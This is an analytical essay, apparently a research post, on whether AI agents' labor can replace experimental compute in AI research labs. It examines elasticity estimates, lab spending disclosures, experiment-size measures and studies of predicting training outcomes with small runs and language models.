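| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimate of 0.89 is hard to reconcile with that description. It implies that raw compute and labor are complements, and a change in how they priced chips was enough to produce it. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.89 would cap the pace of research at roughly 330 times today's, whereas a σ of 2.58 implies no cap. The standard error is about 0.1, so the 0.89 estimate is also compatible with a σ of exactly 1.

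The adaptive account predicts that σ rises over time, which can be checked against the sample from 2020 onwards. In both versions, the estimated σ is lower in the later years than over the full period. But with so few labs, the standard errors are 0.67 and 0.46, so the drop isn't evidence that σ fell and doesn't rule out that it rose.

The last row addresses the concern that something else raised both pay and compute per employee. If researchers became better at using compute, for example, labs might have paid them more and also given them more chips. Whitfill and Wu used only the variation in relative prices that local wages for skilled workers can predict, reasoning that local wages affect a lab's mix of inputs only through what it has to pay. The results barely changed. But most of the change in the relative price came from the falling price of compute, which local wages do not cause.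 Local wages still predict the relative price very well in the raw-compute version, probably because both trend over time. If so, using local wages does not remove the common trend that Whitfill and Wu list among the weaknesses of their analysis.

### Was experimental compute a third of training compute?

The one-third ratio comes from press reports of OpenAI's 2024 accounts, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for serving customers. Epoch AI noticed that the $1 billion was an amortized figure, with the cost spread over "multiple years". If the period was two years, as Epoch AI assumed, OpenAI incurred $2 billion of research compute costs in 2024, and the ratio of research to training becomes two to three even on OpenAI's own definitions. The figures came from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was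 a projection.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows where it draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute. It then separately estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released. The largest run was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It estimated that the final runs cost about $500 million in total, or roughly 10 percent of R&D compute spending. The estimate is rough, but even at the high end of all three ranges, the GPT-4.5 run would have cost about $1.2 billion, still only about a quarter of R&D compute spending.

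So one source implies that experiments used a third as much compute as training, and the other that they used nine times as much. The two don't contradict each other, because they define training differently. About $2.5 billion of what OpenAI called training did not go into the final run of any released model. Whitfill and Wu mixed the two definitions when they multiplied a ratio based on OpenAI's broad definition by the compute of individual published models, which corresponds to the narrow one. For OpenAI in 2024, this method would put experimental compute at about $170 million instead of $4.5 billion, which is too low by a factor of about 27.

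That factor is uncertain. The $4.5 billion includes synthetic data and models that OpenAI trained but never released, which are not strictly experiments. It also measures spending, whereas Whitfill and Wu measured arithmetic. Chips sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and researchers stop to find bugs. If experiments did half as much arithmetic per chip-hour as final runs, the factor would fall to about 14.

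Even an error that large would not change the estimates of σ if it was constant over time. In a regression on logarithms, multiplying experimental compute by 27 in every year changes the intercept but not the slope. The factor can also differ between labs, because each lab has its own intercept. The error would affect the estimates only if the true ratio of experimental to training compute changed over the period, and a single year of data for OpenAI can't show whether it did.

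Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines those disclosures with estimates of the cost of each published model. It finds that final runs took 22.6 percent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. (Cheryl Wu also co-authored the σ estimates.) The low share is therefore not peculiar to OpenAI, since both companies are far smaller. Over the 12 months studied, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. These totals come from prospectuses and are fairly solid, although Z.ai's leaves out hardware it owns. The costs of the final runs are estimates that depend on assumptions about chip prices and how busy the chips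 were.

For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other R&D compute, Z.ai $7.10 and MiniMax $3.40. The one-third assumption is therefore wrong as a description of labs. If the ratio of other R&D compute to final-run spending changed within a single lab by as much as it differs between MiniMax and OpenAI, while labor became ten times more expensive relative to compute, the raw-compute estimate of σ would shift by about 0.44. The experiment-based estimate would shift by the same amount if the ratio moved with relative prices after allowing for the growth of training runs. Neither shift would move an estimate from one side of 1 to the other. To raise the experiment-based σ from −0.10 to 1, the ratio would have to rise about 13-fold for every tenfold change in the relative price. A moderate drift in the true ratio would therefore not overturn either main estimate, and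 it matters less than the choice of unit and the price of chips.

The comparison also shows how copying can look like substitution. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can learn from the leaders' publications, train on the output of the leaders' models, or simply know that something is possible. MiniMax fits this expectation. Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for use in training. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and MiniMax's high share depends heavily on one family of video models, without which it drops to about 12 percent. But if the expectation is right, a follower will need little experimental compute per researcher because another company has already run the experiments. In a data set that mixes leaders and followers, or follows a lab as it moves from one position to the other, this could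 look like labor replacing compute.

### Adding AI systems to the labor side

OpenAI published the most detailed figures on research inference in *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as writing and running code. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices outside customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

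Agents' running time has to be converted into human-equivalent work before it can measure research labor. If an agent-workday is worth a tenth of a human workday, adding 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday raises cognitive labor by 31 percent, and compute per unit of labor falls by 24 percent if experimental compute is unchanged. If it is worth a full human workday, labor is 4.1 times as large and the ratio falls by 76 percent. OpenAI does not give a conversion rate, but it reports that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which suggests that a good part of the agents' time still depends on people.

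Measuring usage in dollars avoids this problem, but the result depends on which price is used. Over 250 working days, the median of $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year, and the 90th percentile of $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million. OpenAI's own cost is lower. Epoch AI's figures for 2024 suggest that the chips cost about half of what customers paid, since OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on serving models that brought in $3.7 billion. The spending ratio should use the cost of the chips, because the same chips could have run experiments. Usage is also very uneven. The median and the 90th percentile imply an average of at least $940 a day, but the true average could be far higher, so the total needed for the ratio can't be calculated from these two figures.

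These figures also cover a different group of people from the headcounts of earlier years. OpenAI counts every member of its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Joining these figures to PitchBook's count of all employees would create a break in the series just when AI labor became important.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, The Decoder reported, while its use of agent tokens (the units of text that models process) had grown about 22-fold. The company acknowledged that such numbers do not directly measure research progress. Because a share cannot exceed 100 percent, this one must have started at 1 percent at most. It could have risen from 0.01 to 1 percent, which would have barely reduced the share left for other uses, or from 0.5 to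 50 percent, which would have cut that share by about half.

Even if the starting point were known, growth in the inference share would not show whether the spending ratio rose or fell. For example, a lab might spend $1 billion a year on researchers and $4 billion on research compute, with 0.1 percent of the compute budget going to research inference. The inference share then grows 100-fold, to 10 percent. If the payroll and compute budget stay the same, spending on experiments falls by a tenth and the spending ratio drops from 4 to about 2.6. If the compute budget triples and the payroll rises to $1.2 billion, spending on experiments rises to $10.8 billion and the ratio rises to 4.5. The same 100-fold increase is therefore compatible with a σ either above or below 1.

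OpenAI's situation looks more like the case with the growing budget. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times its 2025 compute budget. OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. The number would be expected to fall if researchers were thinking harder in order to run fewer experiments, though the count does not measure how large the experiments were. OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the period. Its researchers seem to have had more AI labor and run more experiments at the same time, so these figures give no sign that AI labor replaced experiments.

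OpenAI found that median use of its coding agent Codex among its own active users, measured in output tokens, was 56 times higher in the research department in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 32 times higher in customer support and 13 times higher in the legal department. Lawyers don't run training experiments, so most of the growth in research probably has the same cause as the growth elsewhere, which is that agents became good enough to take over or add to human work. Evidence that agents' work is replacing experiments would have to go beyond this general growth.

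The figures may soon become more informative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers was doubling roughly every month. Four more doublings would take the median from $600 to almost $10,000 a day. Research inference would then compete with experiments for a substantial part of the lab's chips, and managers would have to decide which use was worth more. Their choice would be much stronger evidence about σ than the growth of a very small share is.

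By then, measuring AI labor in FLOP alone will be misleading. Epoch AI also estimated that the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The same computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work, before counting any improvement in the models. An analyst who measured both experiments and AI labor in FLOP would miss this fall in the price of AI labor relative to experiments.

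### What labs could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, and three of them would fill many of these gaps. Whether labor can replace compute is a different question, so the metrics need some adjustment here.

Chan and colleagues propose a headcount metric that covers the number and seniority of AI researchers on each team and leaves out business staff and people who build products on top of existing models. This would correct the main flaw in the PitchBook data. They regard a fall in headcount as a possible sign of automation, but warn that headcount could stay high or even grow because researchers may become more valuable before full automation. Either way, headcount alone relates to substitution between people and AI systems. Their proposal to measure the distribution of performance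 among researchers is more useful for estimating σ. They suggest compute budgets as one possible proxy for performance. Records of how much compute each researcher received would allow comparisons within a lab, although managers don't allocate compute at random.

The compute-distribution metric would divide a lab's FLOP among pre-training, later stages of training, evaluation, experimentation, internal inference and service to customers. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal with external inference, since both grow with the company but automation should speed up only the growth of internal inference. For estimating σ, comparing internal inference with experimentation matters more. Labs probably track their compute closely already, and software could sort the jobs on a cluster by purpose. The obstacle is secrecy, because competitors could use the split to infer how productive a lab's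 research is. Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting to governments as one way around this, possibly with only industry-wide totals published. Totals would show the trend but hide the differences between labs needed to estimate σ.

A lab would find it easier to publish its capital share, which is compute spending as a percentage of all R&D spending. This measure needs only ordinary accounting data, and Chan and colleagues consider it less sensitive. They expect it to rise as AI takes over work from people, but note that larger training runs, changes in chip prices or waste could also raise it. It is also a flawed measure of whether labor is replacing compute, because it counts research inference as compute.

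The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical lab that spends $40 million on people, $40 million on experiments and $20 million on final training runs. It lists four ways the lab could increase its compute spending from $60 million to $100 million while keeping its staff. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the lab does | Research inference | Experiments | Final runs | Capital share | Spending ratio |
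|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 40 | 20 | 60% | 1.0 |
| Adds AI researchers | 40 | 40 | 20 | 71% | 0.5 |
| Runs more experiments | 0 | 80 | 20 | 71% | 2.0 |
| Trains a larger final model | 0 | 40 | 60 | 71% | 1.0 |
| Replaces experiments with AI research | 70 | 10 | 20 | 71% | 0.09 |

The capital share is the same in all four cases, though the lab gives up experiments only in the last. The spending ratio distinguishes the cases better, but it also halves when the lab adds AI researchers and keeps running all its earlier experiments. That fall could still indicate a σ above 1, but it would not show that the lab had saved any compute. To show that, an observer would also need the amount spent on experiments and some sign that research did not slow down.

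The capital share may also have limited room to rise. Compute is already most of AI companies' expenses, according to Epoch AI, although that total includes the cost of serving customers.

Cunningham and colleagues ask labs for the fractions of R&D spending that go to people, data, experimental compute and inference for research, which would separate the cases in the table. They list these fractions among the biggest unknowns that labs could feasibly make public. Stock market listings may reveal part of this breakdown. Denain and Wu found prospectuses to be their best source so far and looked ahead to listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic. But the Chinese filings gave R&D compute as a single total. With a prospectus in that form, outsiders would know the size of the budget but would still have to estimate how much went to final training runs. By 2026 they would also have to estimate how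 much of the rest went to running AI researchers instead of experiments.

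## Measuring whether experiments are getting smaller

A lab can use the same amount of experimental compute for two runs close to the size of its largest model or for thousands of tiny ones. If labor is replacing compute, researchers should be learning more from small runs and doing fewer large ones. Experiment sizes could therefore show substitution that isn't visible in total spending. But experiments can get smaller in more than one sense, and for reasons unrelated to labor.

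### What counts as small

Suppose a lab's largest training run takes 10,000 chip-hours, and an experiment counts as small if it takes less than a hundredth of that. In the first year the lab runs ten experiments, five of 80 chip-hours and five of 320. In the second year it runs eight of 25 chip-hours and two of 900. The total is 2,000 chip-hours in both years. Small runs go from 50 to 80 percent of all runs, while their share of experimental compute drops from 20 to 10 percent. Counting runs would therefore suggest that the lab's experiments had shrunk, even though more of its compute went to large ones.

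Small models can account for most of a project's training runs but a much smaller share of its compute. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to choose the data mix for training language models, trained about 7,200 small trial models in about 6,600 chip-hours and 44 larger models in about 25,000. The small models made up more than 99 percent of these runs but only 21 percent of the compute. One run of the largest model took as many chip-hours as 8,500 runs of the smallest.

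The share of runs that are small also depends on which runs a lab logs. The developers of the speech model Moshi made many short debugging runs, but these used only 3.9 percent of research and development compute, according to *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026). AI agents that debug their own code could multiply such runs and push the share of small runs toward 100 percent without changing what the lab learns from large ones. The share of compute used by small runs is the better measure because adding or omitting many short runs changes it much less.

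Either share needs a threshold that moves with the frontier. If frontier runs grow 4.5-fold a year, an experiment that is 10 percent of the size of a frontier run today will be about 2 percent next year and 0.5 percent the year after. A lab that repeated the same experiments every year would use the same number of chip-hours, but its experiments would shrink relative to the frontier. If those experiments still predict how new frontier models will behave, the lab needs relatively less compute for its research. Otherwise, the experiments have lost much of their value.

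The result also depends on which frontier run the experiments are compared with. The largest model in *LinMix* would be a small experiment at a leading company. Stages of training also differ in size. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the compute behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The final training of the larger base model took about 1.12 million chip-hours, and the later stages that trained it to follow instructions took about 7,100. An experiment that repeated those later stages in full would use less than 1 percent of the base run's compute, but it would still test their methods at full scale. So it makes more sense to compare each experiment with the final run of its own stage.

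### When a small run can stand in for a large one

In Whitfill and Wu's formula, the number of near-frontier experiments is experimental compute divided by training compute, times the extrapolation factor x. A lab whose experimental compute equals three frontier runs can run three near-frontier experiments if x is 1, and 3,000 if x is 1,000. Each of those 3,000 experiments is a thousandth the size of a frontier run, but counts as near-frontier because it provides the information that a frontier-sized run would have provided. An observer who knew only that a lab's experiments were small could not tell whether the lab was short of compute or didn't need more.

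Changes in x can reverse the trend in the number of near-frontier experiments. If the frontier run grows tenfold while experimental compute grows threefold, that number falls by 70 percent when x is constant but triples if x also rises tenfold.

Whitfill and Wu point out that x doesn't affect their estimate of σ as long as it is constant. A rising x does affect it, because labor also became more expensive relative to compute over the years their data cover. Suppose that x rose by d percent for every 1 percent rise in this relative price, on top of any link between x and the size of training runs. The regression would count the effect of x as part of the effect of the price, and would give σ − (1 − σ)d instead of σ. If σ were 0.45 and d were 1, the estimate would be −0.10, the same value they obtained for near-frontier experiments. This match doesn't prove that x rose, since nobody has measured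 d and the data have other faults, but moderate complementarity could look like perfect complementarity in this way.

As AI makes labor cheaper, the relative price falls, so d turns negative if x keeps rising. If σ were still 0.45 and d were −1, the same regression would estimate σ as 1. A rising x, like other biased technical change, can therefore make a constant σ appear to rise.

Alternatively, x may have risen in proportion to the size of training runs. The smallest informative experiment would then have stayed the same absolute size, and raw compute would be the right input. The choice between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, 2.58 and −0.10, therefore depends partly on how x has changed over time.

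### Progress with fewer near-frontier experiments

Nobody has a historical series for x, but Davidson observes that progress did not visibly slow as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, which suggests that x rose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If frontier runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the number of frontier-sized runs the world's chips could carry out falls by about 27 percent a year, or by a factor of about 22 over ten years.

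Davidson's argument depends on what the measures of progress capture. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move to Transformers from an older design called the LSTM, reduced it 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes they did not test raises the total to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year.

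They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data account for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the gains as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. The higher figure is close to the yearly rate implied by the original estimate of 22,000-fold over eleven years.

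These results weaken Davidson's premise. If an algorithm's advantage grows with compute, measured progress continues as long as training runs grow, even if researchers discover nothing new. In one example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of increasingly large Transformers improves by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. Steady progress against an old baseline therefore doesn't show that researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate while near-frontier experiments became scarcer.

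Discoveries also don't necessarily require near-frontier experiments. The Transformer was already several times more efficient in tiny runs, so a lab with little compute could have picked the right design, although it would have greatly underestimated the benefit. The rule for dividing compute is a harder case. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching from the earlier Kaplan rule to the later Chinchilla rule saves about 1 percent of the compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP. The gain rises to 3.7-fold at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, and to about 18-fold at 10^24 FLOP. A lab that compared the two rules at 10^19 FLOP would have seen no reason to switch. More careful work might have helped, since later studies found that the error in the Kaplan rule came only partly from the small size of its inventors' runs, and partly from how they counted parameters and scheduled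 the start of training.

So x depends on the question. It was very large for choosing between the Transformer and the LSTM, but much smaller for choosing between the two rules. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some algorithms may do worse than existing ones at small sizes and better at large ones. AI researchers who simply compared small runs would reject these algorithms, no matter how many researchers there were. If many of the remaining discoveries are of this kind, labor can replace experimental compute only until researchers run out of ideas whose value shows at small scale.

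A defender of small experiments can reply that researchers looked for gains that grow with scale because compute was growing. A lab that expects several times more compute every year has good reason to favor methods that help larger models and drop those that help only small ones. With a fixed stock of chips and plentiful AI labor, it would look for improvements that work at the size its chips can train. The largest run would also stop growing, so near-frontier experiments would stop needing more compute. On this view, the historical record is weak evidence about what else researchers could have found.

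The reply is plausible, but it holds only if there are undiscovered improvements that don't depend on scale. The improvements of this kind that Gundlach and colleagues tested add up to less than a tenfold gain over a decade. That total could be small because few people looked for such improvements or because there were few to find, and we can't tell which from a period of constant compute growth.

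The estimate of progress at the frontier is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues' final experiments took three days on eight chips, and by a rough calculation their largest runs used tens of thousands of times less compute than the models they extrapolated to. Changing the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25 percent, with the curves anchored to measured results, moves the total gain to anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold, or about 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. Even the low end is above the small-scale rate, but the wide range shows that such a long extrapolation is imprecise.

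### What development records reveal

Researchers could answer many of these questions with a log of every run and its size, but developers rarely publish one. Open projects do report development compute and final-run compute separately. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio in Whitfill and Wu's formula. When x is 1, this ratio equals the number of near-frontier experiments. The table combines figures from Morrison and colleagues and *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*.

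| Project | Final runs' share of compute | Development compute ÷ final-run compute |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | 50–67% | 0.5–1 |
| BLOOM (partial figures) | 31% | 2.2 |
| Olmo 3 | 18% | 4.6 |
| Moshi | under 4% | over 24 |

The range for the earlier OLMo models comes from two accounts of the same study. On either account, the ratio rose at least fourfold between generations, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a constant ratio. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of training stages. A project that only pre-trains a model has one major cycle of development, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

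Development took 68.5 percent of the compute for Olmo 3's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and 97.5 percent for the next stage, which uses more carefully chosen data. With that compute, researchers could have repeated the final pre-training runs about twice and the final runs of the next stage 39 times. For reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, they could have repeated the final runs between 10 and 13 times. Pre-training experiments have to be relatively small because full-size ones take too much compute. A lab that moves its research from pre-training to later stages will therefore run more experiments close to full size, even if neither σ nor its methods have changed.

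The line between an experiment and a final run is not always clear. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, describes multiple experiments to find good settings for reinforcement learning. After the first release, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The extension took about 113,000 chip-hours, more than the final reinforcement learning for the original model. If a different run had performed better, this one would have been counted as a large experiment.

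For commercial labs, the closest thing to a log of experiments is OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter, which reached its highest level in August 2026 while the company's compute was also growing. Average experiment size is compute per experimenter divided by experiments per experimenter, so it could have risen or fallen. For example, if compute per experimenter tripled while the count doubled, the average experiment would have grown by half. If the frontier run grew 4.5-fold over the same period, the average experiment would still have shrunk by two-thirds relative to it. OpenAI could show which way the average moved by publishing total chip-hours alongside the count.

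On August 7, OpenAI restricted research on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. These numbers imply that Astra-class models went from about a quarter of reinforcement learning compute to about a tenth. A measure of the share of experiments run on the largest models would have dropped sharply because of the security rule. Researchers had other uses for the chips, but OpenAI doesn't report whether work on the other models answered the same questions.

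In Autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, an AI agent ran about 700 very small experiments on a single chip and found about 20 improvements. When Karpathy transferred them to a larger model, they produced an 11 percent gain, an average of about half a percent each. The small runs had therefore found changes that still helped at a larger size. But the larger model was itself tiny by commercial standards, so the result is weak evidence about an x in the thousands. Karpathy also had no program of large experiments that the agent's work could have replaced.

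### Replacing large runs or adding small ones

Small experiments take much less human effort when AI agents write the code and read the results. A lab would probably respond by running more of them, even if it still needed every large run. In the example below, a small run uses 1 unit of compute, a large run uses 100, and the frontier run stays the same size.

| What the lab does | Small runs | Large runs | Total compute | Small runs' share of runs | Small runs' share of compute |
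|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 91% | 9% |
| Adds small runs | 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 99% | 50% |
| Replaces large runs with small ones | 1,000 | 2 | 1,200 | 99.8% | 83% |
| Only cuts large runs | 100 | 2 | 300 | 98% | 33% |

Both shares rise whether a lab replaces large runs with small ones, only adds small ones, or only cuts large ones, so neither share can identify substitution by itself. The total compute used for large runs falls if the lab replaces or cuts them, but not if it only adds small ones. To tell replacement from a cut, an observer also has to know whether research kept its pace.

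When a lab's budget is growing, it may do more large runs even if each discovery requires fewer. A better measure is therefore the compute used in large runs per improvement adopted in the lab's frontier model. If ten improvements used to take ten large runs and now take two, with more labor behind each improvement, the lab has probably replaced compute with labor. It might also have skipped some tests and accepted more failures, especially if it was in a hurry. Comparing each improvement's expected gain with its gain at full size would reveal this, and would also show how well methods for predicting large-scale results work.

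The measure should use the compute that runs consumed instead of their planned size. Suppose a lab starts ten large runs of 100 units each and stops six of them after 20 units because the early results look poor. It uses 520 units instead of 1,000, even though it still started ten large runs. AI labor may be well suited to saving compute this way. In an October 2026 update, OpenAI estimated that agents working without human help succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs, compared with 35 percent in launching them. But monitoring tasks include looking for faults as well as judging whether a run is worth finishing, and OpenAI doesn't say how often agents' monitoring led researchers to stop a run early.

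OpenAI has now published two of the three quantities this test requires, at least in rough form. Its researchers are using far more AI labor, and its models don't seem to be improving more slowly. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of model capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's index, which uses different benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI has not published the third quantity, the compute it uses for large experiments. If that compute has grown as fast as the company's total compute, the record number of experiments probably comes from small runs added to the usual large ones.

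## Measuring spending on research tools and performance predictors, and what it saves

A fall in the compute that labs use for large experiments would be a late sign of substitution. A lab first has to build tools that save compute, then check them against large runs until researchers trust the tools enough to skip some of those runs. Spending on these tools could therefore rise well before the ratio of compute to labor changes.

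A lab's experimental compute may rise while it is building a tool. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used about 820,000 H100 chip-hours to test how well small models predict which training data will suit larger ones, which would cost about $1.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. An observer who tracked only compute spending during such a project would see a rise, rather than the fall expected from substitution.

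### Predicting large runs from small ones

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as training compute grows. A lab trains several small models of increasing size, fits a curve to their errors, and reads off the value at the size it cares about. The simplest curve that Magnusson and colleagues used is

L = A/C^α + E

where L is the error, C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and α set how fast the rest shrinks. An S-shaped curve then converts the error into a score on a benchmark. The lab pays for a few small runs and some analysis instead of a full-size run for every option.

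The best value for a setting such as the learning rate depends on the size of the model. With hyperparameter transfer, a lab searches for the best value on a small model and uses a rule to convert it for a large one. If the search takes 20 runs and each small run uses 1 percent of the compute of a full-size run, the search uses as much compute as a fifth of one full-size run, instead of 20 full-size runs. Magnusson and colleagues relied on rules that set the learning rate for each model size. They did not test the rules separately, so their results don't show how much compute such rules save.

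One study tested whether small models can be used to choose training data for larger ones. It trained 1,050 models, covering 25 data sets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. It then compared data sets in pairs, counting the better one as the one that gave the largest models the higher average score on ten benchmarks. Ranking the data sets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models picked the better one in about 80 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training a model of that size takes about 2 percent of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run. Comparing all 25 data sets at the small size and training one large model on the winner would use about as much compute as 1.6 large runs, instead of the 25 needed to compare them all at the large size.

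None of the eight versions of scaling-law extrapolation tested led to better decisions than this simple ranking for the same compute. Extrapolation should have an advantage when one data set overtakes another as models grow. Either overtaking rarely changed the outcome, or the fitted curves were too noisy to predict it.

Changing how the small models were scored helped more. Small models get most hard questions wrong, so counting right answers reveals little about them. The probability a model assigns to the right answer is more informative, because it can rise while the model is still getting the question wrong. With this kind of measure, runs using 0.01 percent of the compute predicted more than 80 percent of comparisons on several benchmarks, including two coding tests that had looked unpredictable. Better analysis extracted more information from the same runs, which is a clear case of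 thought saving compute. But predictions for two math benchmarks stayed close to guesswork, and so did those for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, until the runs were about as large as the target. The target models were also tiny by commercial standards.

### Stopping poor runs early

Stopping a poor training run early requires judging from the first part of its curve how it will end. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can make this judgment. They collected 682 real training runs, showed each model the first 20 percent of a run along with its settings, description and code, and asked the model to predict the rest.

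They then replayed ten groups of pre-training runs in which researchers had compared different settings. GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run per group to continue past the 20 percent mark. On average, the chosen run finished within 1 percent of the best one, measured as a share of the spread between the best and worst results in its group. This took about two-thirds less compute than finishing every run.

But a lab can get much of that saving without a language model by continuing whichever runs are ahead at the 20 percent mark. To do as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, that rule had to continue a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol used 33.5 and 42.6 percent less compute than the rule, and these figures better measure what the extra labor contributed.

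For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts were no better than the simple rule. This is a serious limitation, because the developers of Olmo 3 ran reinforcement learning experiments much closer to full size than their pre-training experiments. Language models were also poor at spotting runs about to fail. Shortly before a failure, the best model rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one only about three times in four.

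In another test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the first 20 percent of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end with the lower error in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead early on would have been right 46 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted an effect size of 0.098, fairly close to the measured 0.116. This suggests that prior knowledge can help predict outcomes that early results don't reveal. However, all 36 pairs involved the same code change, so this is closer to one correct prediction than to 36.

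### Predicting which idea will win

A lab saves the most compute if it can judge an idea before running any experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether language models could predict which of two competing methods from conference papers did better on most benchmarks. Their system combined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 older pairs with a tool that searched for related papers. It was right for 77 percent of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without the extra training did no better than guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right for 64.4 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for majority votes of five human experts.

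A lab needs predictions about unpublished ideas. On pairs of such ideas, the system answered 21 of 33 correctly, or 63.6 percent. With so few pairs, the confidence interval runs from a little under 50 percent to nearly 80 percent, so the result is consistent with guessing.

Newer models can beat guessing without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI systems propose and test 288 changes to small machine-learning programs, and asked five models to predict the results. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the right direction for 82 percent of the changes. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning that a straight-line fit between predicted and actual results explains about half of the variation. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a lab that followed Claude's top choice would get about 70 percent of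 the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea.

Frontier research is probably harder to predict than the experiments in this test. The runs lasted at most 15 minutes, and Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to be ones that would make the result worse. A lab chooses among ideas that somebody expects to help, and those are likely to be harder to tell apart.

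In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied choices closer to those a lab makes. They collected 2,653 experiments that had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, and had Claude Opus 5 choose 3 of every 16 candidate experiments. They measured how much gain it lost when its three choices didn't include the best candidate.

| How the three experiments were chosen | Loss, 100-million-parameter model (bits per byte) | Loss, 7-billion-parameter coding model (percentage points) |
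|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0132 | 4.16 |
| By Opus 5 without past results | 0.0028 | 2.20 |
| By Opus 5 with past results | 0.0007 | 0.83 |

Bits per byte measures how badly a model predicts text. Past results from other models also improved the choices in four of five cases and made them slightly worse in the fifth.

Predictions can be wrong when they ignore context. For example, a simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help a model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted the size of the harm almost exactly without any past results. However, all the pre-training experiments used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so they are weak evidence about predictions for frontier models.

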